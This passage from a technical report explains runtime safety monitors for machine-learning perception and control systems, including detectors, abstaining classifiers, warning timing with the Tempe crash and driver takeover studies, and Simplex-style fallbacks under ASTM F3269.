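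4. It rejects the picture if d exceeds a limit that, say, 99 per cent of ordinary pictures stay below.

Suppose two features have means of 4 and 10 and standard deviations of 1 and 2. A new picture with feature values of 7 and 14 is 3 standard deviations from the first mean and 2 from the second, so its combined distance is d = √(3² + 2²) ≈ 3.6. If the features follow independent normal distributions, the 99 per cent limit is about 3.0, and the detector rejects the picture. The Mahalanobis distance extends this calculation to features that vary together.

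An energy detector uses the scores z that a classifier computes for its categories:

E = −ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

In the earlier example of the deer on the runway, the scores were 8 for "vehicle" and 2 for "aircraft", which gave "vehicle" a probability of 99.8 per cent. The energy is −8. If real vehicles typically score about 15, their energy is about −15, and a limit of −12 separates the deer from the vehicles. Unlike the probability, the energy depends on the size of the scores as well as the difference between them. But a deer may also get high scores. With scores of 16 and 10, the probability would still be 99.8 per cent, and the energy of −16 would pass the check.

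The third detector measures disagreement within an ensemble of networks. Engineers average the networks' probabilities, calculate the entropy of that average, and subtract the average entropy of the separate networks. Entropy measures uncertainty, and for two categories it ranges from 0 for certainty to 1 bit for an even split. If one network gives "vehicle" 99 per cent and another gives "aircraft" 99 per cent, the average is an even split with an entropy of 1 bit. Each network alone has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so the disagreement is 0.92 bits. If both networks give an even split because the picture is ambiguous, the disagreement is zero.

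A distance detector fails if the features don't capture what makes the input unusual. A network that has learned only to separate vehicles from aircraft may have no feature that distinguishes a deer from a small vehicle.

### The monitors on runway pictures

Dario and colleagues built one monitor of each kind for a small runway detector called YOLOv5-n. They used synthetic pictures from the same runway data set as the corner-finding experiment in the previous section. 64 per cent of the data set's training pictures met their definition of the operational design domain, and they discarded the rest. They trained the detector on 6,410 pictures of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 other runways.

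The domain monitor checks that the aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and within set limits for sideways position and orientation. The domain definition also requires clear daylight, but the monitor could not check for it because the data set has no weather records. The monitor depends on other instruments, such as a satellite receiver, for the aircraft's position, so it would be of little help if the camera were replacing a failed receiver.

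The out-of-distribution monitor measures each picture's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects the picture if any of the four is extreme compared with the training set. The model-scope monitor uses the values in the network's last layer before the output. It groups correct detections from training by these values and defines a box around each group, with a minimum and a maximum for every value. In use, it rejects a detection whose values fall outside all the boxes.

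A detection counted as correct only if the predicted and true rectangles shared at least 70 per cent of the area they covered together. By this strict standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the test pictures. Dario and colleagues also report that it found 78.1 per cent of the runways, which would imply an error rate of at least 21.9 per cent. In the table, hazard is the share of all pictures on which the detector is wrong, and lost availability is the share on which it is right but the monitor rejects the answer. The last column is calculated from the others.

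| Monitor | Hazard removed | Hazard left | Availability lost | Errors among rejected pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because the three together remove nearly as much hazard as the sum of what each removes alone. However, rejecting pictures at random would also remove hazard, since about 20 per cent of the rejected pictures would be ones the detector had got wrong. The domain and out-of-distribution monitors did only slightly better than random rejection. Together, the three monitors rejected 40.8 per cent of the pictures and removed 9.7 points of hazard, while rejecting the same number at random would have removed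 8.2. The detector was still wrong on 17.7 per cent of the pictures that all three accepted.

The car example in the section on requirements allowed a monitor to miss at most one dangerous error in 10,000. Together, these three monitors missed more than half. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability alone too high for safety-critical use.

In these results, familiarity was also only loosely related to correctness. The detector was wrong on 19.5 per cent of the pictures that passed both the domain and the out-of-distribution checks, almost the same as its overall error rate. These pictures had ordinary statistics and were taken from permitted positions.

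Dario and colleagues altered the test pictures with five kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths. In the thickest artificial fog, the detector was right on 71 per cent of the pictures. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected 95 per cent of these pictures, so the detector had been right on most of those it rejected. A designer might accept losing these correct answers if such fog is rare.

No monitor worked well on every disturbance. Medium "frosted" blur raised the detector's error rate to 38.6 per cent, but the out-of-distribution monitor rejected no more pictures than usual, presumably because the blur barely changed the four properties it measures. Under the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6 per cent of the pictures, and the model-scope monitor caught only about one error in 17. Dario and colleagues explain that this monitor depends on the same network that the noise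 disturbs. It also examines the rectangles the network draws, so it may have nothing to examine when the network misses the runway.

### Letting a classifier withhold its answer

A rejection turns a possible wrong answer into a missing one, which may be easier for the rest of the system to handle. Railway control systems, for example, exchange messages in regular cycles and treat a component that stays silent for many cycles as faulty. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, by Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, proposes building classifiers into critical systems on this principle. A fail-controlled classifier may answer correctly, answer wrongly or give no answer, and ideally it withholds every wrong answer and no correct ones.

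They compare the choice with an exam in which wrong answers lose marks. If a correct answer gains 1 mark, a wrong one loses c and a blank scores 0, answering pays only when the probability p of being right satisfies

p − c(1 − p) > 0, so p > c/(1 + c).

A penalty of 9 marks requires 90 per cent confidence, and a penalty of 999 requires 99.9 per cent. The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated in that range. Conformal prediction can also set the limit, under the assumptions described earlier.

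Changing the limit gives a curve of the error rate against the share of inputs answered. The curve is flat if inputs are rejected at random, but with a useful detector the error rate falls quickly as fewer inputs are answered. Zoppi and colleagues tested several ways of triggering a rejection on six data sets, three of tables and three of images. One set, CICIDS18, records network traffic during normal use and attacks. They left some kinds of attack out of the training data, so that 20 per cent of the test cases were of an unknown kind. The results below are for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and the error rates are calculated from the published figures.

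| What triggers a rejection | Share answered | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 12.3% |
| Confidence below 80% | 99.9% | 12.3% |
| Confidence below a limit tuned for this model | 90.3% | 4.3% |
| A separate check of the input | 76.9% | 3.1% |
| The tuned limit or the input check | 75.6% | 3.0% |

The fixed limit of 80 per cent withheld almost no answers, because the forest was nearly always more confident than that, even when it was wrong. The same limit withheld 62 per cent of the answers from a simpler model, logistic regression. A confidence limit therefore has to be set separately for each model. The tuned limit removed about two-thirds of the errors by withholding a tenth of the answers. The input check withheld another 15 per cent, but only about one in nine of those answers was wrong.

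On MetroPT, a set of records from a control system with air and oil leaks, the input check cut an XGBoost model's wrong answers from 12.6 per cent of all cases to 0.13 per cent, and over 99 per cent of the answers it withheld were wrong. But the check was a decision tree, which has to learn from labelled examples of known and unknown cases, so it may not work as well on a failure that nobody has an example of.

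Pictures were harder. When AlexNet, an older network, was tested on the STL-10 picture set, the most cautious design reduced wrong answers from 41 to 14 per cent of all pictures, but it also reduced correct answers from 59 to 34 per cent.

### SPROUT

The Florence group has also developed SPROUT, a monitor that combines several warning signs and needs no access to the classifier's internal values. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) defines nine measures of uncertainty. One counts how many of the nearest training examples the classifier puts in the same category as the new case. Another uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and tries to rebuild it, on the principle that it rebuilds unfamiliar inputs badly. Others check whether different classifiers agree with the monitored one.

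A second model, the adjudicator, learns from past errors how to turn these measures into a decision to accept or reject. For tabular data, Khokhar and colleagues trained the adjudicator on 26 data sets and tested it on five others, then repeated this with different splits of the data sets. The measures still have to be fitted to each new data set, but the adjudicator does not. Khokhar and colleagues also tested an image version on four data sets.

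SPROUT's best result was with logistic regression on SDN20, another set of network attacks. The classifier was wrong on 22.6 per cent of cases, and SPROUT withheld all of those answers and almost no correct ones. With AlexNet on pictures of food, wrong answers fell from 16.7 to 3.3 per cent of the total. On pictures of flowers and faces, they fell only slightly. For classifiers trained without labelled examples, SPROUT at least halved the errors but still missed many.

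On tabular data, comparisons with other classifiers made up about 87 per cent of the feature importance in SPROUT's adjudicator, while the autoencoder and the nearest examples together made up about 2 per cent. This suggests that, at least on these data, disagreement between classifiers reveals more errors than unfamiliarity does. On SDN20, SPROUT compared logistic regression with stronger models such as XGBoost, so part of the gain may come from having a better classifier available. In that case, a designer could use the better classifier instead.

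The extra classifiers also take time. SPROUT made classification four to five times slower, which may use up much of the time to alert when that time is short.

### Scoring a monitor by its effect on the system

The table of runway results scores each picture separately and treats every error as equally dangerous. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, introduced the three measures in a more general form. Let S be a score for the safety of what happens after an output, and M a score for the progress of the system's task:

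hazard removed = average of [S with the monitor − S without it]

hazard left = average of [S with a perfect model − S with the monitor]

availability lost = average of [M without the monitor − M with it].

The first two add up to the hazard of the model on its own. Engineers have to decide what S and M count, and their choice can reverse the assessment of a monitor.

Guerin and colleagues demonstrated a monitor on a simulated car that brakes when its detector finds a pedestrian ahead. They ran one scenario 53 times with different disturbances, such as smoke, sun glare and missing patches of the picture. The monitor checked the pictures' contrast and whether detections were consistent from one picture to the next, and stopped the car if either check failed.

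| What is scored | Hazard removed | Hazard left | Availability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in single pictures | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

On single pictures, the monitor caught three-quarters of the errors with few false alarms. In the simulated drives, it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced driving time by 80 percentage points. One false alarm ended a drive, so even a low false-alarm rate per picture stopped most drives early. The estimate of "half" is rough because it is based on about eight accidents, of which the monitor prevented four.

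A false alarm can also reduce safety. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for a drone that must choose an emergency landing site. If the monitor rejects a good site, the drone may have no safe alternative and open its parachute where it is. When they scored the monitor on individual landing sites, it removed 0.805 of the hazard and left 0.195. When they scored it on where the drone finally landed, it removed 0.108 and left 0.212.

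In the runway results, the model-scope monitor is more accurate than the domain monitor (77.2 per cent against 68.5 per cent) but leaves more hazard (16.2 per cent against 15.6 per cent). Accuracy is the share of pictures on which a monitor makes the right decision, or 100 per cent minus the hazard left and the availability lost. It gives false alarms and missed errors the same weight, so the model-scope monitor scores higher because it raises fewer false alarms.

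That difference amounts to only about 13 pictures, but it can be much larger when some errors matter more than others. Suppose a car's detector misses a pedestrian in 100 pictures, 90 times on the pavement and 10 times in the car's path. Two monitors raise the same number of false alarms:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses on the pavement caught | 88 of 90 | 50 of 90 |
| Misses in the car's path caught | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
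| All misses caught | 90% | 59% |
| Dangerous misses left | 8 | 1 |

Monitor A scores better on any measure that counts all errors equally, but it leaves eight times as much danger. This could happen if it detects poor light at the edges of the picture but not in the middle of the road.

Two later papers follow the same approach. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the three measures to compare monitors for automated cars. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey by Guerin and colleagues, recommends evaluating a monitor as part of the system it protects. It describes tests that run the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the accidents avoided and the needless interventions. Such tests depend on how realistic the simulator is. In the pedestrian example, the car stopped instantly, which no real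 car can do.

### Language models that may decline to answer

A language model that advises a doctor or a plant operator can also withhold an answer. The simplest method is to instruct or train it to reply that it does not know. This relies on the model to detect its own errors, so a confident mistake still reaches the user.

Designers can instead use the probabilities that the model assigns to its words, but these mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the phrasing. "5 mg", "five milligrams" and "0.005 g" are the same dose, and the model may divide the probability among them. A consistency check avoids this problem by comparing meanings:

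1. The system puts the same question to the model ten times, with some randomness in the choice of words.
2. It groups the answers that mean the same thing.
3. It withholds the answer if the largest group is too small, for example fewer than eight of the ten.

Comparing a model's repeated answers to the same question works like measuring disagreement within an ensemble, but with only one model. It catches errors that vary between attempts, such as an invented dose, but not errors that the model repeats every time, perhaps because its training text or the document supplied with the question contains an outdated guideline.

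Suppose the model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. When asked again, it varies its answers in 60 of those cases and repeats the same mistake in the other 40. If the check withholds the 60 and also 135 of the 900 correct answers, 805 answers remain, of which 40 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10 to about 5 per cent. Asking each question a hundred times would not reduce it further, because the remaining errors are all consistent.

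Grouping longer pieces of advice by meaning usually requires another language model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, and that model can be wrong. The check also withholds good advice when a question has several right answers, such as two equally suitable antibiotics.

Missing information is especially dangerous because repeating the question may not reveal the problem. If a doctor asks for a child's dose without giving the child's weight, the model may assume 20 kg every time and give ten identical answers. An ordinary program can prevent this by withholding the question from the model until the weight is present and the drug is on an approved list. This applies operational design domain monitoring to text and does not require an estimate of the model's confidence. Other checks are still needed, because the model can still give a wrong answer to a complete question about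 an approved drug.

Withholding advice can also harm patients, because a nurse who gets no answer at night may have to wait for a doctor. As with the drone, hospitals would need to count the harm from withheld answers together with the harm from wrong ones.

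## Warning people in time

When a monitor rejects an output, someone still has to find out and act. The warning passes through several stages, and each takes some of the time left before harm occurs.

### The stages of a warning

The first stage is onset, when the error passes the alert limit. The monitor then has to detect the error, confirm it over several readings and display a warning. The person has to notice the warning, understand it and act, and the action needs time to take effect.

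The time to alert runs from onset to an effective warning. The response and its effect come later, but they also have to fit into the time that the hazard allows:

t(detection) + t(confirmation) + t(display) + t(response) + t(effect) ≤ t(harm),

where t(harm) is the time from onset to the harm. The invented figures below are for a car at 130 km/h, or 36 m per second, that starts to drift because its lane-finding model has failed.

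| Stage | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the next reading shows the error | 0.1 s | 4 m |
| Confirmation: two more readings agree | 0.2 s | 7 m |
| Display: a sound and a light come on | 0.2 s | 7 m |
| Response: the driver takes the wheel | 2.7 s | 98 m |
| Effect: the car returns to its lane | 1.0 s | 36 m |
| Total | 4.2 s | 152 m |

The driver's response takes almost two-thirds of the total. A computer that worked twice as fast would save only a quarter of a second.

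### What confirmation gains and costs

Suppose a monitor takes ten readings a second, and random noise makes 1 in 100 of them look like a fault. If every such reading set off the alarm, there would be 360 false alarms an hour. Designers usually make the monitor wait for several bad readings in a row. If the noise in each reading is independent, the probability of n false readings in a row is

pⁿ,

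where p is the probability for one reading. With p = 0.01 and n = 3, this is one in a million, or one false alarm in about 28 hours. With n = 5, it is about one in 30 years of continuous use.

Three bad readings in a row take 0.2 seconds longer to collect than one, and five take 0.4 seconds longer. The delay grows if noise sometimes hides a real fault. If the monitor misses the fault in 1 reading out of 10, it needs an average of 3.7 readings to get three bad ones in a row, and 6.9 to get five.

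The calculation fails if one cause affects many readings. Suppose a tenth of the false readings come from low sun, which dazzles the camera for two seconds at a time. That is 36 false readings an hour in runs of 20, so the monitor gives almost two false alarms an hour whether it waits for three readings or five. Waiting for more than two seconds would prevent these alarms, but the car would travel over 72 m in that time.

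Missed detections can also persist. If a model fails to recognise a pedestrian in a dark coat, 30 nearly identical pictures of her repeat the error and do not confirm that the road is clear. Useful confirmation has to come from a source that the same cause is unlikely to affect. If low sun impairs a camera, for example, that source could be radar.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and video.

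| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the system classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification changes repeatedly between "other" and "vehicle" | |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the path, and plans to steer round her | |
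| 1.2 | Predicts a collision with a bicycle and suppresses braking for one second | |
| About 1.0 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg when she was still about 107 m away, but the system did not recognise the danger for another 4.4 seconds. It predicted an object's path from its previous positions, but discarded these each time the object's classification changed. As a result, it never combined several seconds of detections into the path of a person crossing the road. The software also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and its operators had occasionally encountered such pedestrians.

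If avoiding a collision needed braking harder than 7 m/s², Uber's system delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it used this delay because it feared false alarms, which would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The operator was supposed to intervene during that second, but the system didn't alert her when the delay began.

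Based on the published speeds, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the wait began. Braking as hard as possible on that road would have stopped it in about 21 m, so even instant braking would barely have been enough. When the wait ended, the car had about 3.5 m left. The system was designed not to brake hard just to soften a crash it could no longer avoid, and the car hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h.

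The operator had been streaming a television show and spent about a third of the driving time looking down. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. This estimate appears cautious because it subtracts the car's whole stopping time, about 2 seconds, from the time available, although a braking car travels only half as far in that time as one at constant speed.

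About 19 minutes earlier, the system had alerted the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. If she responded that quickly again, she would have needed an alert about 4 seconds before the impact to stop in time, but the alert came 0.2 seconds before.

Volvo's collision warning and automatic brakes were switched off during the test, partly because their radar could interfere with Uber's. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, these systems would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. Without needing the driver to respond, the car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

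Uber later changed its software to keep an object's previous positions when the object was reclassified, and gradually removed the one-second wait. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. That was Uber's own assessment, but it suggests most of the lost time could be recovered before the warning stage.

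### How long drivers take to respond

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the warning, or from a visible hazard, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies' 520 average times, for different groups and conditions, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

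Much of the variation comes from urgency. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues summarise, drivers took over in an average of 1.14 seconds when they had 3 seconds available, and 3.04 seconds when they had 7. Some of the extra time is useful, because drivers check their mirrors and adjust their position before taking over. A quick response can also be a bad one, such as a violent swerve.

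Comparisons within the same studies isolate other influences:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device in the hand | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Sound instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s faster |

The effects of closed eyes and of sound are based on five or fewer studies each. Drivers respond faster with practice, and most experiments tested the same people repeatedly, which suggests that many of them underestimate how long drivers would take to respond on the road. A driver whose car has worked for months without trouble has had almost no recent practice when a real emergency occurs.

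In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that drivers with a secondary task responded more slowly and less consistently to non-urgent requests to take control. Response times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for 26 people in a simulator at 70 miles an hour (113 km/h), according to the trade magazine Eureka. The slowest driver would have travelled about 800 m before taking control. The researchers advise designers to consider this range as well as the average (University of Southampton, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 2017).

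The average takeover time is a poor guide to how long the slowest drivers take. Suppose that takeover times average 3 seconds and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About 1 driver in 18,000 would take longer than 10 seconds if the standard deviation were 1 second, and about 1 in 90 would if it were 2 seconds. A study with 20 drivers, a common size in this field, would usually include no driver that slow in either case.

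Zhang and colleagues found that groups with slower average responses also varied more, so the average gives some indication of how slow the slowest responses are. However, the averages leave out drivers who did not respond, and nearly all the studies used simulators. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe. Drivers who fall asleep may be too rare for the experiments to measure, but such cases matter most for integrity.

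Even a small share of drivers who respond too late can use up the whole risk budget. The car in the section on requirements had a budget of 10⁻⁸ per hour and a model that made a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours. If 1 driver in 90 responded too late, about 10⁻⁶ errors per hour would go unhandled, a hundred times the budget, even if the monitor detected every error immediately. Such a design therefore needs other protection besides a warning to the driver.

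### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

UN Regulation 157 sets the rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car within a motorway lane and prompt the driver to take over when necessary. It entered into force on 22 January 2021 (United Nations, 2020). The first version covered speeds of up to 60 km/h, and RDW's *ALKS*, a guide from the Dutch vehicle authority, describes the system as mainly a traffic-jam assistant. Amendments in force since 4 January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*).

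The request to take over is called a transition demand. If the driver does not respond, the system normally waits at least ten seconds from the start of the demand before it begins a manoeuvre to stop the car. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 m in ten seconds. It would travel about 98 m in the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but more than 900 m if the driver took 25.7 seconds.

During those ten seconds, the system must still manage all situations, including failures, according to the copy of the regulation published by MarkLines. This is realistic when the motorway is about to end or one of several sensors has failed. It is much harder when the model has already misjudged the car's position in the lane. In the earlier lane-keeping example, the car had only 0.36 seconds between the alert limit and the edge of the lane. The ten seconds give the driver time to take over from a working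 system, but a wrong output needs a much faster response from another part of the car.

The regulation also requires the car's built-in displays to stop showing films or other entertainment as soon as the transition demand begins. This does not stop the driver from using a phone, and handheld devices caused one of the largest delays in the takeover studies.

The United Nations vehicle standards forum adopted a broader regulation in June 2026, numbered 185 in the final draft, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes it as part of the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented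 safety argument and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks. The regulation does not rely on a single warning time for its safety case, but a manufacturer whose system still hands control to a person would probably have to justify the warning time in its safety argument.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* put the regulation's entry into force at about a month after its adoption. Regulation 157 took almost seven months, so that estimate may be too early. A takeover request is useless in a vehicle with no driver, so the vehicle needs an automatic fallback.

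### One true alarm in a hundred

Even an accurate monitor can give mostly false alarms if the hazard is rare. Suppose a hazard is present in 1 minute out of 10,000. The monitor raises an alarm in 99 per cent of the hazardous minutes and in 1 per cent of the safe ones. In a million minutes, the numbers are:

| | Hazard present | No hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarms | 99 | 9,999 |

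Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are true, or about 1 in 102. The general formula is

P(hazard | alarm) = hd / [hd + (1 − h)f],

where h is the share of minutes with a hazard, d is the share of those in which the monitor raises an alarm, and f is the false alarm rate in the other minutes. Raising d from 99 to 100 per cent would barely change the result. For half of the alarms to be true, f would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

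A second monitor can achieve this if its errors are independent of the first monitor's. If both have the same error rates and the system warns only when both detect a hazard, it catches 98 of the 100 hazards and gives about 100 false alarms.

People's reactions also affect the comparison. Suppose an operator responds in time to half of the alarms from the single monitor, because nearly all of them are false, but to 95 per cent of the alarms from the pair. The single monitor detects 99 hazards, and the operator deals with about 50 of them. The pair detects 98, and the operator deals with about 93, so the pair gives more protection. These response rates are invented, and a designer would have to measure them with people who had used the system long enough to know how often it was wrong.

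### Ignored alarms and inattentive people

Bedside monitors in hospitals sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, oxygen level or blood pressure crosses a limit, but a loose sensor or a patient turning over can also set them off. On a busy ward, nurses hear many alarms that need no action, and they may respond more slowly, turn down the volume or widen the limits. Hospitals call this problem alarm fatigue. These reactions are understandable, but they can delay help for a patient who needs it.

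In a cockpit, an alarm can also fail because the crew misunderstand it. In August 2005, as a Helios Airways Boeing 737 climbed away from Cyprus, a horn sounded because cabin pressure was low. On the ground, the same horn meant that the aircraft was not correctly set for take-off, and the crew mistook it for that warning. They lost consciousness, and all 121 people on board died.

People stop watching a system that rarely fails, and reducing false alarms does not solve this problem. The NTSB calls it automation complacency and cites evidence from air traffic control, aviation accidents, simulated industrial plants and the grounding of a passenger ship. In the research it reviews, people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. A better driving model may therefore leave its human supervisor less prepared for the remaining errors. This undermines the common argument that a person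 behind the wheel makes an imperfect system safe to test.

Designers can address both problems by grading their warnings. Airliners separate warnings that need immediate action from cautions that can wait, and they suppress many less urgent alerts during take-off. A car could use a gentle signal for an unconfirmed hazard and a loud alarm for a confirmed one. In Tempe, Uber's system delayed the operator's alert for as long as it delayed hard braking, although a needless sound is much less dangerous than needless hard braking. Without the delay, the alert would still have come only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and too many early alerts would teach operators to ignore them.

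The takeover studies support using sound or vibration, since a driver who is reading may not see a light. Signals that also indicated the hazard's direction did not make drivers take over faster, but Zhang and colleagues point out that these signals might still help drivers choose the right action. Because practice had a larger effect than most changes to the signal, they recommend putting more effort into preparing and training drivers.

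A system can also monitor the operator. Before the crash, Uber's cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Afterward, Uber installed a camera that detects when the operator has looked away from the road for several seconds, alerts the operator at once and reports the lapse to a supervisor. The alert reaches inattentive operators before a hazard appears, while they still have time to look up. Uber also put a second person back in each car.

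## Switching automatically to a safe fallback

When a person cannot respond in time, another part of the system has to take over from the model. Engineers use the term "run-time assurance" for a runtime monitor together with the action it triggers, which may be a shutdown, a braking manoeuvre or a complete change of controller.

### The Simplex architecture

The standard design, called Simplex, has three parts: an advanced controller that performs well but nobody can prove safe, a simple safety controller that engineers can verify, and decision logic that switches between them. The advanced controller may be a neural network, complex software or even a human pilot, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the two controllers don't have to do the same job. For example,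 the advanced controller may drive a car across a city while the safety controller can only stop it.

The decision logic has to act while the fallback can still succeed. Suppose a car travels towards an obstacle at v = 10 m/s, the switch and the brakes take t = 0.5 seconds to act, and the car then brakes at a = 2 m/s². It needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a) = 5 + 25 = 30 m.

A switch 29 m from the obstacle is too late, even if the model has done nothing wrong so far and might have braked a moment later. The condition for switching therefore depends on whether the fallback can still stop the car, not on whether the model has failed. The fallback needs 110 m to stop the car at 20 m/s, and 55 m at 10 m/s on a slippery road that halves the braking.

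The distance must also allow for acceleration and measurement error. The model is still in control during the half-second delay, and if it accelerates at 2 m/s², the car reaches 11 m/s before it brakes and needs 35.5 m. The measured distance may be wrong, so with a protection level of 3 m the car must switch to the fallback when it measures 38.5 m.

The model may operate only within the region formed by all combinations of speed and distance from which the car can still stop. If engineers estimate this region too cautiously, the fallback takes over unnecessarily. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that calculates the region during operation to suit current conditions and switches among several safety controllers to enlarge it. The system kept a mobile robot safe despite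 injected faults.

Some fallbacks are too complex to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with a check at every step. Before the system carries out the model's next command, it checks whether the fallback would still have a safe plan afterwards. If so, it stores that plan and allows the command; otherwise, it carries out the last plan it stored. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the aircraft did not collide.

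In the traditional design, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) retrains the neural network while the fallback is in control, then returns control to the network when this is safe. A system that returns control too readily may switch back and forth many times a second. Designers can prevent this by leaving a gap between the condition for switching to the fallback and the condition for switching back, for example by switching to the brakes at 30 m and back to the model only at 50 m.

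### What ASTM F3269 requires

The standards organisation ASTM International publishes a standard, F3269, for aircraft with functions that engineers cannot verify by the usual aviation methods. ASTM wrote it mainly for drones. The 2021 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, defines two limits. The outer limit marks the edge of safe behaviour, and crossing it counts as a failure of the whole arrangement. The monitor has to start the fallback at an inner limit, called the trigger threshold. For the car, the obstacle is the outer limit and the trigger threshold is 30 m before it.

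| Part | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Evaluates behaviour continuously, detects when the aircraft is about to leave the safe state, and selects one source of commands at a time |
| Switch | Takes its selection only from the monitor and always passes on commands from exactly one source |
| Fallback | Uses only checked data, has commands ready when the monitor selects it, and keeps the aircraft inside the outer limit |
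| Whole system | Allows for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, switches without dangerous jolts, and detects failures of its own parts |

The standard also recommends an acceptable false alarm rate and advises designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for a well-designed model. Unlike these recommendations, the entries in the table are mandatory for anyone who claims to follow the standard.

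Designers must also work out where the protection applies, which the standard calls coverage:

coverage = (F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …),

where each F is the set of conditions in which one fallback works, and each M is the set in which one monitor works. At least one of each has to work. For example, a drone's fallback may be to land straight down, which is safe over a field but not over a motorway. Its monitor may work over both, but the coverage includes only the field. The standard allows use of the system only within its coverage, so a designer who wants to fly over the motorway has to add another fallback.

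### Boeing's taxiing network

In an early demonstration of this design, engineers at Collins Aerospace added run-time assurance to an experimental Boeing system for steering aircraft on the ground. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a neural network that used camera pictures to estimate how far the aircraft was from the centreline. Three monitors estimated the same distance using conventional methods. One used GPS velocities, one found the painted line with ordinary image processing, and one used measured accelerations. The system relied on whichever monitor had the highest confidence. Another monitor checked whether the pictures resembled the training data, which helped determine when to resume normal taxiing.

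The fallback could slow the aircraft or halt it. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. It also avoids unnecessary stops on the runway, where a stationary aircraft can obstruct others.

The engineers tested the design with networks they had deliberately trained badly. They trained one only on morning pictures and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another on afternoon pictures and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These runs show that the mechanism can work, but they are too few to give a failure rate. The engineers also used formal specifications to generate the logic that selects monitors and issues commands, with a proof of correctness. The proof does not cover errors in the GPS signal or the camera picture.

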